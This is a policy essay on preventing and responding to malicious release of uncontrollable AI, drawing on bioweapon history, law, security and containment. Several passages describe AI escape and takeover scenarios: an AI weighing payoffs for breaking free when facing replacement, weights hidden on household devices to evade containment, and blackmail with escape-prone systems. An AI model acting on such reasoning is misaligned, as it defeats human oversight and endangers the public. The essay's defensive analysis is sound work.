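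These were probably not the real reasons, or at least not the main ones. *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), Jonathan Tucker's review of a book by Ed Regis, calls them "demonstrably false". None of the agents in the American arsenal, which included anthrax and botulinum toxin, spread from person to person, so they could not have caused a global epidemic. Field trials had also shown that they behaved fairly predictably. In the largest of a series of tests over the Pacific in 1964, a cloud of bacteria 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

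Tucker finds other explanations more plausible. American planners feared that poorer countries would build biological weapons as a cheap way to counter the US nuclear arsenal, and Nixon wanted to persuade them that such weapons had little military use. He may also have hoped to deflect criticism of the American use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

*G* was small because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads gained little from anthrax. If *G* is 0.1 and *L* is 20, even a 0.5% chance of disaster is enough to deter an actor. AI has far more uses than anthrax, for criminals as well as for armies, so the American decision is weak evidence that anyone would give up an AI system for fear of losing control of it.

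The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, but it kept its biological programme, which Tucker says came to dwarf the others in scale and scope. It joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but continued the work in secret. The danger to its own citizens, some of whom died in the Sverdlovsk leak, did not make the Soviet government stop.

Japan had already used disease as a weapon in 1940, when its aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese towns and outbreaks followed. The people most at risk were Chinese, so Japan expected others to bear the loss. Shiro Ishii, the army doctor behind the programme, had set out to make the effects of disease more predictable and controllable. An actor worried about losing control can respond as Ishii did and work to reduce *q* instead of giving up the weapon.

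Regis rejects the idea that armies have avoided biological weapons for fear of infecting their own side. That danger hardly applies when bombers or missiles deliver the germs far from home. Distance would offer much less protection from an AI that spreads over the internet. The NotPetya malware, for example, infected computers in Russia, the country blamed for releasing it. On this point, Russell's argument is stronger for AI than for most of the biological weapons that armies have built.

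Contagious agents are a closer match, and they seem to deter states more than terrorists. *Misuse Risks*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, notes that a pandemic may be useless to a state because it spreads slowly and kills indiscriminately, but terrorists could still choose to release one. Bostrom thinks that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought biological weapons, would probably have used them. Aum's followers believed that the cult would protect them, so *L* seemed small to them, however large it really was.

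CeSIA also cites an estimate that in 2022 about 30,000 people had the skills to follow basic protocols for assembling viruses. Nobody is known to have used those skills to start a pandemic. This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that fear restrained anyone. Most of those people presumably have no wish to kill, and the few who might may lack a suitable virus, the equipment or the money.

Tucker attributes much of states' restraint in using poison and disease as weapons to disgust, since people have regarded such weapons as dishonourable since the Middle Ages. Regis disagrees, arguing that dying of an infection is no worse than dying of burns or radiation. If Tucker is right, a moral taboo might serve Russell's purpose better than a warning about suicide, because a person who finds an act disgusting doesn't need to work out whether *q* is above 4.8% before rejecting it. But there is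 no old taboo against releasing software, and hundreds of millions of people enjoy using AI.

A norm can reduce risk even when some actors break it. Regis calls Nixon's decision naive because the Soviet Union and others cheated, but Tucker replies that many more states would probably have built biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. In the earlier example, cutting the number of actors from 100 to 20 would lower the chance of a release from 87% to 33%. A shared understanding of the kind Russell wants could plausibly also reduce the number of actors, mainly by persuading states and companies that have other ways to get what they want.

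### Release as a threat

An actor who fears losing control may hold back, but he may also try to profit from other people's fear of it. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, suggested in the 1950s that an adversary might build a doomsday weapon to blackmail the whole world. Turchin and Denkenberger apply the idea to AI in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, though they say that nobody is known to have built such a weapon.

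In their scenario, an AI slightly more capable than people blackmails humanity with the threat of extinction to gain power. They add that even a benevolent AI might do this if it only weighed harms against benefits. Even if it expected to have to carry out the threat 99 times in 100, the plan would still look worthwhile if it judged the benefit of winning to be more than 99 times the harm of human extinction. A human blackmailer could more simply threaten that, unless he gets what he wants, he will release an AI he cannot recall.

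A blackmailer's victims might reasonably doubt that he would carry out his threat, because once they refuse, doing so would endanger him and bring him no ransom. The economist Thomas Schelling described a way round this, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". The blackmailer does something that might cause a disaster, rather than promising to cause one, and keeps doing it until the other side gives in.

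Suppose an extortionist with an unsafe AI system demands a ransom of 5 from a city. If the system escaped, he would lose 20 and the city would lose 1,000. If he threatens to release it deliberately, the city can see that he would lose 20 and gain nothing by doing so. But if he runs it with weak containment, so that it has a 1% chance of escaping each day, his expected loss is 0.2 a day and the city's is 10. The city would do better to pay 5 than to wait another day, while he can continue for about 25 days before his total expected losses match the ransom. By then there is a 22% chance that the system has escaped. So this kind of threat can be credible even if he would never release the system on purpose, and the system can escape and cause a disaster without either side intending it.

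He could also set up an automatic release that happens unless he cancels it. This makes the threat more believable because he no longer has to bring himself to carry it out. But he has to convince the city that the mechanism exists and works, and a fault in it or his sudden death could release the system even after the city had paid.

Such a threat is hard to set up, because the blackmailer must be able to hold the system back if he is paid but unable to recall it if he isn't. Someone with poor control over his AI can frighten people easily but will struggle to assure them that paying will keep them safe, since the system is likely to escape anyway. By contrast, a hospital pays ordinary extortionists because it expects them to be able to undo the damage. Victims of NotPetya had no reason to pay once they learned that nobody could recover their disks.

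Paying a blackmailer also reduces the risk less when many people could make the same threat. He keeps his copy of the weights and can demand money again, and a rival may have the same model. If the city paid off one of the 100 actors in the earlier example, the chance of a release would fall only from 86.7% to 86.5%. A threat to release an open-weight model that anyone can download is therefore worth little, unless the blackmailer has trained it to do something that other copies can't.

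The most credible threat would probably come from a state about to lose a war. It could keep the system in a guarded building and show foreign experts enough of it to convince them. Its leaders might also expect to die if they lost, which would give their enemies good reason to believe they would carry out the threat. Such a government would want everybody else to accept Russell's view that uncontrolled AI is suicidal, because countries that had signed declarations saying so would find it hard to deny that they were afraid.

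## Can governments and developers stop such a system before it is released?

The threat of prison may deter a malicious actor who isn't afraid of his own system. If it doesn't, governments and developers can try to keep capable models, and the chips that run them, out of his reach. These two approaches, deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial, can each stop some of the people who might release an unsafe AI, but a hostile government can largely ignore both inside its own borders.

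### Who fears punishment?

Punishment deters someone only if investigators can find out that he released the system, a court can reach him, and he minds the sentence.

Investigators may have more trouble finding a malicious actor who has lost control of his AI. They often catch online criminals by tracing the money and commands that pass between a criminal and his software, and those exchanges may end when the software stops responding to him. For example, Hugging Face couldn't identify its attacker in July 2026 until OpenAI came forward.

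Many of the people whom investigators do identify are hard to prosecute because they live in another country. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military officers over NotPetya and other cyberattacks, but Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. The officers can probably avoid an American trial by staying in Russia.

A likely prison sentence makes releasing the system less attractive. The actor who put the chance of losing control at 3% expected to gain 0.37 by releasing his system. If he counts prison as a loss of 10 on the same scale, he holds back only if he thinks the chance of conviction is above 3.7%. An extortionist wants to be free to spend his ransom, so he would lose a lot by going to prison. The threat of prison does not deter someone who expects to die in his own attack.

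The law can still hinder such a man through other people. Some of his suppliers and accomplices may want to live, so the threat of prison can deter them even if it can't deter him. Police can also arrest someone for preparing a crime. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that sanctions often apply to an attempt whether or not it did any harm, so an incompetent assassin can still be charged with attempted murder. A court could likewise punish someone whose AI escaped before it reached its target.

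Heavy penalties would discourage an operator from admitting that his agent had escaped, and fear of prison already gives criminals a reason to leave their agents unsupervised. Competition authorities have a similar problem with secret price-fixing, and many offer leniency to the first company that confesses. It might be worth reducing the sentence of an operator who gave an early warning, even if he deserved the full one.

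### Treaties on cybercrime

In 2019, Russell suggested expanding the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, as a template for later international efforts against uncontrolled AI. The treaty's members, about 80 countries, must outlaw breaking into computers, damaging data and disrupting systems. Each also keeps a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests from foreign police.

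The convention covers much of what someone who builds AI to do harm would do. It bans making or distributing a program "designed or adapted" mainly for computer crime, if the maker intends somebody to use it that way. A criminal who retrained a model to break into computers could well be covered. A developer who published an ordinary open-weight model would not be, and neither would a hobbyist who lost control of an agent he had set up for a lawful purpose. The convention's offences concern computers, so someone who used an AI only to plan a bombing would have to be prosecuted under other laws. Russia and China have not joined the convention.

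The newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could eventually reach more countries. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, and countries can sign it until 31 December 2026, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime. The United Nations said 71 states and the European Union signed at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. A year later, 95 states had signed, according to a Russian prosecution official in Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026).

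Signing the convention does not bind a country to its terms, and it needs 40 full parties to take effect. Qatar was the first to ratify, according to VietnamPlus' *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention*. Vietnam followed in April 2026, and Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a Dutch government record, dates Azerbaijan's ratification to the same month. In late September, Vietnam's deputy foreign minister was still urging other countries to ratify faster, as Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Việt Nam kêu gọi các quốc gia thành viên LHQ đẩy nhanh* (2026) reported. The convention is therefore probably a long way from taking effect.

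The UN treaty's offences resemble those of the Budapest Convention, and neither treaty has an offence specific to AI. The UN treaty also helps governments collect and share electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Fast sharing of evidence would be valuable against an AI that spreads across borders, but human rights groups have objected that repressive governments could use these powers against dissidents. The powers would also apply to a journalist whose government had made her work a crime that serious.

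### Bills about uncontrollable AI

No major country appears to have made it a crime in itself to release an AI that nobody can control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the closest U.S. proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026, but it has not become law.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution. A new federal department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability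 to subvert shutdown commands.

The bill itself goes further. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that the bill lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. One trait is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors have said today's models can do. The article therefore argues that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current products because of what later ones might do.

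It also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. But recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, is the right standard for Dr. Evil. He does not intend to lose control, so a law that required intent would miss the part of his conduct that worries Russell most.

The bill also suits his case less well because it defines the forbidden systems by what they can do, whereas the danger also depends on whether their owner can stop them. The model in the Toronto worm was small and a year old, and probably had not reached any of these thresholds. Casar's more recent idea of a "skinny" bill against AI that builds better AI would help even less against someone who downloads a finished model and has no interest in research.

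An earlier bill, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit the most powerful models for federal testing and would fine those that didn't at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Congress Docket's summary says that the bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lists loss of control as an adverse incident. The bill would catch a careless company, but a gang would not submit its model for testing and would struggle to pay the fine.

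The US government relies on developers to cooperate. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September, ten House members from both parties asked for faster action on pending bills, citing AI agents that had escaped controlled environments.

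A narrower offence might address the danger better than any of these bills. A legislature could make it a crime to release a system that copies itself onto other people's machines without their consent, with a heavier sentence for anyone who had no tested way to stop it. Hardly any honest business needs to release such a system, so the law would burden few of them. It would mostly punish acts that are already crimes, but the heavier sentence would give criminals a reason to keep control of their systems.

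### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell divide AI misuse into three stages, which they call the misuse chain. First, the actor gets the capabilities he needs. Second, he uses them and the harm reaches its victims. Third, others respond. In an email fraud, a company might refuse the fraudster an account at the first stage, a spam filter might catch his emails at the second, and the police might arrest him at the third.

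Governments can also respond by changing the rules. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho, and officials took the comments seriously until he told them what he had done. The US government's website for public comments later added tests meant to keep out automated submissions.

| Measure | Stage where it acts | Whom it stops best | Main cost |
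|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Capabilities | Thieves and disloyal employees | Slower research, more vetting of staff |
| Screening customers for computing power | Capabilities | People who need many chips | Customers' privacy |
| Withholding or delaying open release | Capabilities | People who can't train their own model | Less outside research |
| Monitoring hosted models | Capabilities, and evidence for the response | Customers who reuse one account | Users' privacy |
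| Criminal penalties | Response | People who fear prison | Caution among honest developers |

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures at the later stages. A bank that examines a suspicious payment knows more about it than a developer who has to guess, months earlier, what a model's users will want. But they make an exception for misuse that is very harmful and hard to defend against or punish afterwards. This exception probably covers a system that may escape its owner, because arresting the owner does not stop the copies. More of the prevention then has to happen at the first stage.

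### How blunt can a measure be?

Almost any restriction on AI also hinders honest people. Anderljung and Hazell suggest comparing the two effects with a formula. If a measure blocks whatever it catches, the formula comes to

(misuses ÷ uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught).

Above 1, the measure does more good than harm.

Suppose one use in 10,000 is criminal, and the average crime does 1,000 times as much harm as an honest use does good. The first two factors then multiply to 0.1. An early OpenAI tool for recognizing AI-written text caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. For a filter with that accuracy, the third factor would be 26 ÷ 9, or about 2.9, and the score would be 0.29. Because that is below 1, the filter would do more harm than good. Withholding a model from everybody blocks criminal and honest uses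 equally, so the third factor is 1 and the score is 0.1.

If the average crime did 100,000 times as much harm as an honest use does good, the filter would score 29 and withholding the model would score 10. So one can support a very blunt measure for a model that would help someone make a pathogen but oppose it for one that writes fraudulent letters. The harm per misuse should include the chance of an escape. Anderljung and Hazell leave it out because they don't count accidents as misuse. But even a small chance of a very harmful escape could raise the score a lot.

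### Securing weights

Protecting weights mainly denies a malicious actor the closed models, which are several months ahead of the open ones. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere which security measures matter most. The paper's ten most important measures include a tamper-proof hardware module that holds a model's weights, and chips that protect weights even while the model is running. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

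In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend protecting model weights against theft by terrorists and disloyal employees, but not by the most capable states. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.) They think that trying to fully protect the weights from a superpower would drive away many of the researchers American companies depend on, because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most of these companies. They also argue that theft by a rival state may be far less dangerous than a public release, which would give the weights to every terrorist as well.

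Another suggestion is that a company could announce that it has hidden backdoors in its model's weights, whether or not it has. This would take little effort and might deter a nervous thief, who could never be sure that the stolen model would follow his instructions and would have one more reason to fear losing control of it.

### Screening customers and tracking chips

Anderljung and Hazell write that cloud companies and chip sellers probably already check their customers against American trade blacklists, and suggest extending these checks to other likely abusers. The checks could become stricter as a customer buys more computing power, so a student renting one chip for an afternoon would answer few questions.

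Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the recipient, and most owners would need one for every resale. A chip could measure how long signals take to reach several known landmarks and calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country it is in. It could also stop working unless its digital permit is renewed periodically. They concede that these measures would reduce smuggling but not end it.

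These checks do little against small models. In 2021 two researchers changed a drug-discovery program called MegaSyn so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Because the program ran on a laptop, no seller of computing power could have noticed. Someone would still have to make the molecules, and the companies that synthesize chemicals can screen orders. Criminals who run their agents on hijacked computers also avoid the checks, because they aren't customers. Screening is most useful against someone who wants to train a large model or run many copies of one in a data centre.

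### Watching hosted models

A company that hosts a model can review a customer's whole record. It would have good reason to investigate a customer who requested a hundred similar persuasive emails to elderly strangers, even though one such request would prove nothing. Anderljung and Hazell advise companies to keep some of their detection methods secret because people can evade methods they know about, as drivers do with speed cameras. They also suggest keeping logs that police could consult with a warrant, which would help identify who was responsible for misuse.

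The drawback is that companies keep records of what people ask in private. Someone who asks about poisons may be a novelist, or a parent whose child has just swallowed something. Because the companies' methods are secret, a user who loses her account will also find it hard to learn why. And a criminal can divide his work among several companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator did for his hobby project. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing threat and incident reports second in importance. Sharing would help companies recognize such a customer, but if the reports named him, one company's mistake could lock an innocent person out everywhere.

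### Withholding open models

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* recommends offering the riskiest models only through a service that the developer controls, and not developing some of them at all. A developer can also release a model in stages. OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019, watched for misuse, and published the full model in November. A similar delay today would give software companies time to fix the flaws that a new model can find, but it would not stop an actor who is willing to wait.

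Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that is as good at virology as an expert. The ban wouldn't affect most open models. It also wouldn't cover a model that is good only at copying itself and hacking, though such a model may be more likely to escape than one that is good at virology.

Advocates of open models have a serious case. Academics who can't access a model can't study its faults properly, which Anderljung and Hazell count as a real drawback of restricting access. Much of what we know about emergent misalignment and AI worms comes from people who could inspect a model and retrain it. Small companies and poorer countries can adapt an open model to their needs without asking a foreign supplier for permission. Wide access also makes it harder for a few people to gain the exclusive control that a coup would require. Some advocates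 also argue that AI helps defenders more than attackers, so wide release makes everyone safer. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this for biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, where they think the attacker has a strong advantage.

The answer to that last disagreement probably depends on the ability involved. A bank can use an open model to find and fix its own weaknesses, but nobody can immunise people against a new virus overnight. The argument about exclusive control is harder to answer, and it supports withholding only a few models, stating the reasons, and giving outside researchers access.

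There is also the practical objection that a rule about open weights would not have much effect unless at least the United States and China adopted it. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would not have kept either from a criminal, but it would have stopped American researchers and companies from publishing alternatives.

### Sabotage between states

States can't arrest each other, but they can damage each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence based on this, called mutual assured AI malfunction. Suppose one country races to build an AI that would let it dominate the others. Its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it, so they will sabotage the project before it finishes. A government that expects this has much less reason to start.

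The sabotage would begin with espionage. A rival could then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, which would be hard to distinguish from bad luck. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, then to bombing, and finally to wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation largely exists already. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long, and hackers and insiders could still get in.

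Unlike Russell's warning, this threat could restrain a government that does not fear losing control. It is mainly deterrence by denial, because it makes the project unlikely to work. It also addresses a weakness of self-deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control, whereas Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere.

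*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the philosophers who wrote *Misalignment or misuse?*, lists preventive war among the risks that could kill at least 100 million people. ("AGI" means AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every mental task.) A threat of sabotage relies on the belief that the first country with AGI will dominate the rest. If governments believe this, they also have a reason to attack before a rival gets there, especially if the rival can't convincingly promise not to use its advantage.

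Hendrycks and colleagues share this worry and propose ways to reduce the risk. They say governments should make the steps of escalation known in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war, and should be able to disable a project by hacking instead of bombing it. They also say countries should build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. These measures would help, but rivals would have to agree on several of them while preparing to attack each other's computers. Governments may also disagree about which projects are dangerous, and many of the best models come from companies that also serve millions of ordinary customers.

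The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly argue against racing and accept that carefully designed deterrence might be part of the alternative. As they describe it, advocates of racing assume that each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing then gives a country a higher payoff whatever the other does. But if a credible threat of sabotage pushed the lone racer's payoff below 3, each country would do best to hold back for as long as the other did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would rather rely on cooperation. They think advocates of racing underestimate its dangers and overestimate the prize, in which case holding back may be in a country's interest even without the threat.

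Better security could weaken this kind of deterrence. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study gave their highest ranking to a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. The more such a strategy succeeds, the less a rival can count on stopping a dangerous project. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore accept some exposure to superpowers, but a company's security staff may not want to leave its systems open to foreign spies.

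Hendrycks and colleagues say that mutual sabotage works only if rational actors hold the most dangerous capabilities. They consider terrorists and small pariah states too unpredictable for it, so they propose a separate plan to deny these groups chips, model weights and unrestricted access to hosted models. Saboteurs also have to find their target. Satellite images can reveal a data centre the size of a small town, but not a gang using a rented server and a downloaded model.

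### Can a state be answerable for its criminals?

Under international law, a state is generally responsible for what private people do only if it directs or controls them, or adopts their acts as its own. But it must not knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held it responsible in 1949 because it must have known about them and had given no warning.

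A government that received good evidence of a gang preparing an AI worm in its capital, and did nothing, would be in a similar position to Albania. A government that had never looked could claim it didn't know. Apart from any direct effect on the gang, chip licences and customer checks would make that claim harder to believe. But the duty would hardly apply to a government whose companies lawfully publish a model that criminals abroad later retrain.

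Countries have accepted stricter duties for other weapons. In 2004 the UN Security Council required all states to outlaw attempts by private groups to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It has passed no equivalent for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that rivals have also helped each other out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States started a programme to help secure Russia's enriched uranium and chemical weapons, since neither country wanted terrorists to have them. The same reasoning applies to AI weights that only a few companies hold, but weights can't be secured once they are public.

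In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

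The incident channel may be the most useful of these against malicious actors. An AI that attacks American hospitals from hijacked computers in Shanghai could look like an act of war, and Beijing would need a quick way to deny that the AI was its own and to offer help. Washington would have a reason to doubt the denial, because the Soviet Union lied for years about the Sverdlovsk leak.

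## Could a system be stopped once it is loose?

Once an AI has escaped its owner's control, the owner may have no way to stop it. Other people could threaten the AI itself, but a threat works only if the AI has something to lose and can expect to keep it by holding back.

### Deterring the AI

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that threats would deter a highly capable AI outside human control. Writing from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they argue that deterrence requires an adversary that notices threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and they think such an AI is unlikely to do this. Economic sanctions and lawsuits may have no effect on it, and bombing one data centre may not matter much if it has copies in others.

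They assume an AI that can already copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy. They also assume that it acts to preserve itself, which slightly weakens their conclusion because such a system has something to lose. The difficulty may be finding a threat that people could carry out against every copy.

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University is more hopeful in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, but he considers an earlier moment, when an AI is still deciding whether to seize control. If people could clearly cut it off and survive the disruption, it would be less likely to succeed and might not try. This strategy, known as deterrence by denial, assumes that the AI plans ahead, judges its chances reasonably well and believes that governments would order a shutdown that hurt their own citizens. Food reserves could help deter an AI by making a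 threat to cut the power more believable.

Suppose an AI gets a payoff of 100 if it breaks free for good, 0 if it tries and fails, and 10 if it keeps working as people intend. It should try only if its chance of success is above 10%, so defences that cut the chance from 20% to 5% would deter it. But if it expects its developers to replace it next month, holding back is worth roughly 0, and even a 5% chance is worth taking. Gruetzemacher also warns that a system in that position may take significant risks.

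Neither paper offers much hope of deterring Dr. Evil's AI. He decides to release it, so the AI doesn't have to weigh the risk of release. Once it is loose, it can expect people to delete it whatever it does. If he trained it to cause destruction without regard for its own survival, threatening to delete it could deter it only by showing that its attack would fail.

### Detection, containment and recovery

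The usual plan for responding to a computer break-in is to detect it, confirm it, contain it, remove the intruder and recover. Gruetzemacher adapts this plan to catastrophic losses of control, but his framework does not cover detection or confirmation.

Those first two steps may be the hardest. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected its intruders but couldn't tell whose they were. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on RAND exercises about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and stress the need to work out quickly who or what is responsible. Generous and colleagues want governments to study rogue AI on a machine with no outside connection. They also worry that developers train AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour, which they compare to giving an enemy the war plans.

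The more destructive a response is, the more certain officials need to be that the danger is real. Suppose a loose AI would do 1,000 units of harm and cutting a country's networks would prevent all of it. If the cut does 50 units of harm, it is worth making once the chance that the danger is real exceeds 5%. If the cut does 500 units, the chance must exceed 50%. Gathering that much evidence takes time, and in the earlier growth model with no recall, the number of copies doubled about every three and a half days.

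Containment means denying the AI what it needs to run. At global scale, that includes data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes. The mildest affect no more than a single data centre. The next include shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network, and the most extreme involve shutting down power and production across wide areas. He suggests that officials use a class of measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would cause.

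He recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices crash, for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. If an AI resists control, he recommends that officials escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. Dr. Evil's system would usually be the kind that resists control. An automatic breaker could even help Dr. Evil, because by triggering it falsely he could make the authorities cause the damage for him.

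The type of escape that seems easiest for a criminal to achieve is what Gruetzemacher calls a swarm, in which many agents run on cloud servers and household devices. No single agent is very capable, but there are too many to remove easily, and the authorities may not control the devices they run on. Shutting off a country's electricity to stop the swarm would probably do more harm than the swarm itself, so people might have to live with it, as they do with ordinary malware.

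Even successful containment may be temporary. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that governments are lifting their restrictions, it reassembles the AI and restarts it with instructions the AI wrote beforehand. To rule this out, people might have to replace the equipment or leave it disconnected indefinitely.

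Recovery would then include repairing the damage from the response. A network shutdown that lasted days could break the supply chains for food and medicine. Gruetzemacher expects the most extreme measures to affect billions of people, so he wants governments to prepare for the shutdown as well as for the AI.

### Shutting down the world's computers

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, by Vermeer (2025) of RAND, examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice and worldwide. It covers only an AI that threatens a catastrophe and has spread, or is likely to spread, around the world.

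One option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each blast would send out an electromagnetic pulse that produces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. But the pulse is near full strength only over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take around 150 warheads. A building with metal siding and no windows also weakens the pulse tenfold. The power grid is more exposed than a well-built data centre, so the attack might hurt people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

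Another option is to shut down the internet. One way would be to turn off the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into the numeric addresses that computers use. Twelve organizations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the 13 root servers. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most look-ups would still work for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numeric addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the AI might still find a route, and people would have to organize the clean-up without the internet.

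Vermeer concludes that the existing tools may not work, which makes prevention more important. His assessment is bleak partly because he considers only global measures that one country could take alone. He says officials who know where the AI is running would probably do better to cut the power to the data centres there. He also thinks planning with other countries beforehand could create more options.

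### How WannaCry stopped

The ransomware worm WannaCry shows how much can depend on luck. On 12 May 2017, it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS), and the NHS estimated that it had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The United States later blamed North Korea.

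In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins describes how he stopped the worm. He obtained a copy, noticed that it tried to contact a web address nobody owned, and registered the address. He had registered several thousand such addresses over the previous year, because he could see how far malware had spread from the infected machines that contacted them.

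That evening an employee told him that registering the address had set off the encryption. Hutchins tested this and found the opposite. The worm quit when it could reach the address and encrypted his test machine when he blocked the connection. He suspects its authors meant the check to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer for every address, even ones that don't exist. Once he had registered the address, any new infection that could reach it quit, as if it were running on a test system.

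Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that somebody was bound to register the address, since researchers routinely do this. It was lucky that the worm's developers had written it to quit when the address responded. Hutchins warned that they could remove the check and try again. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, also warned in the *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017), "Next time, we're not going to get so lucky." A surviving copy of an adaptive AI might be able to work out why the others had stopped and remove the check itself.

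The hospitals' response shows that containment can be disruptive even on a small scale. The worm locked 34 trusts out of devices. Another 46, which the NHS did not class as infected, reported disruption. Some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because central advice hadn't reached them in time. The health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally, so it wasn't clear who was in charge, and some organizations called the local police. Staff kept in touch through WhatsApp on their own phones, which they couldn't have done if the response had included shutting down the mobile networks.

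### Using AI against AI

A loose AI might act too quickly for people to stop it by such methods. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a proposal, which he attributes to Bostrom and others, to use beneficial superintelligent AI to find and destroy malicious or misbehaving AI.

Vermeer considers a version of this that he calls hunter/killer AI, which would break into the machines a rogue AI had taken over and delete it. The hunter could have the use of whole data centres, while its target might have to rely on hijacked devices for computing power. But a hunter that had to wait for human approval might be too slow, and one given enough freedom to win might escape control too. He also considers "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. The Morris worm used up computing power in this way by accident. A built-in off switch would let people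 remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it first.

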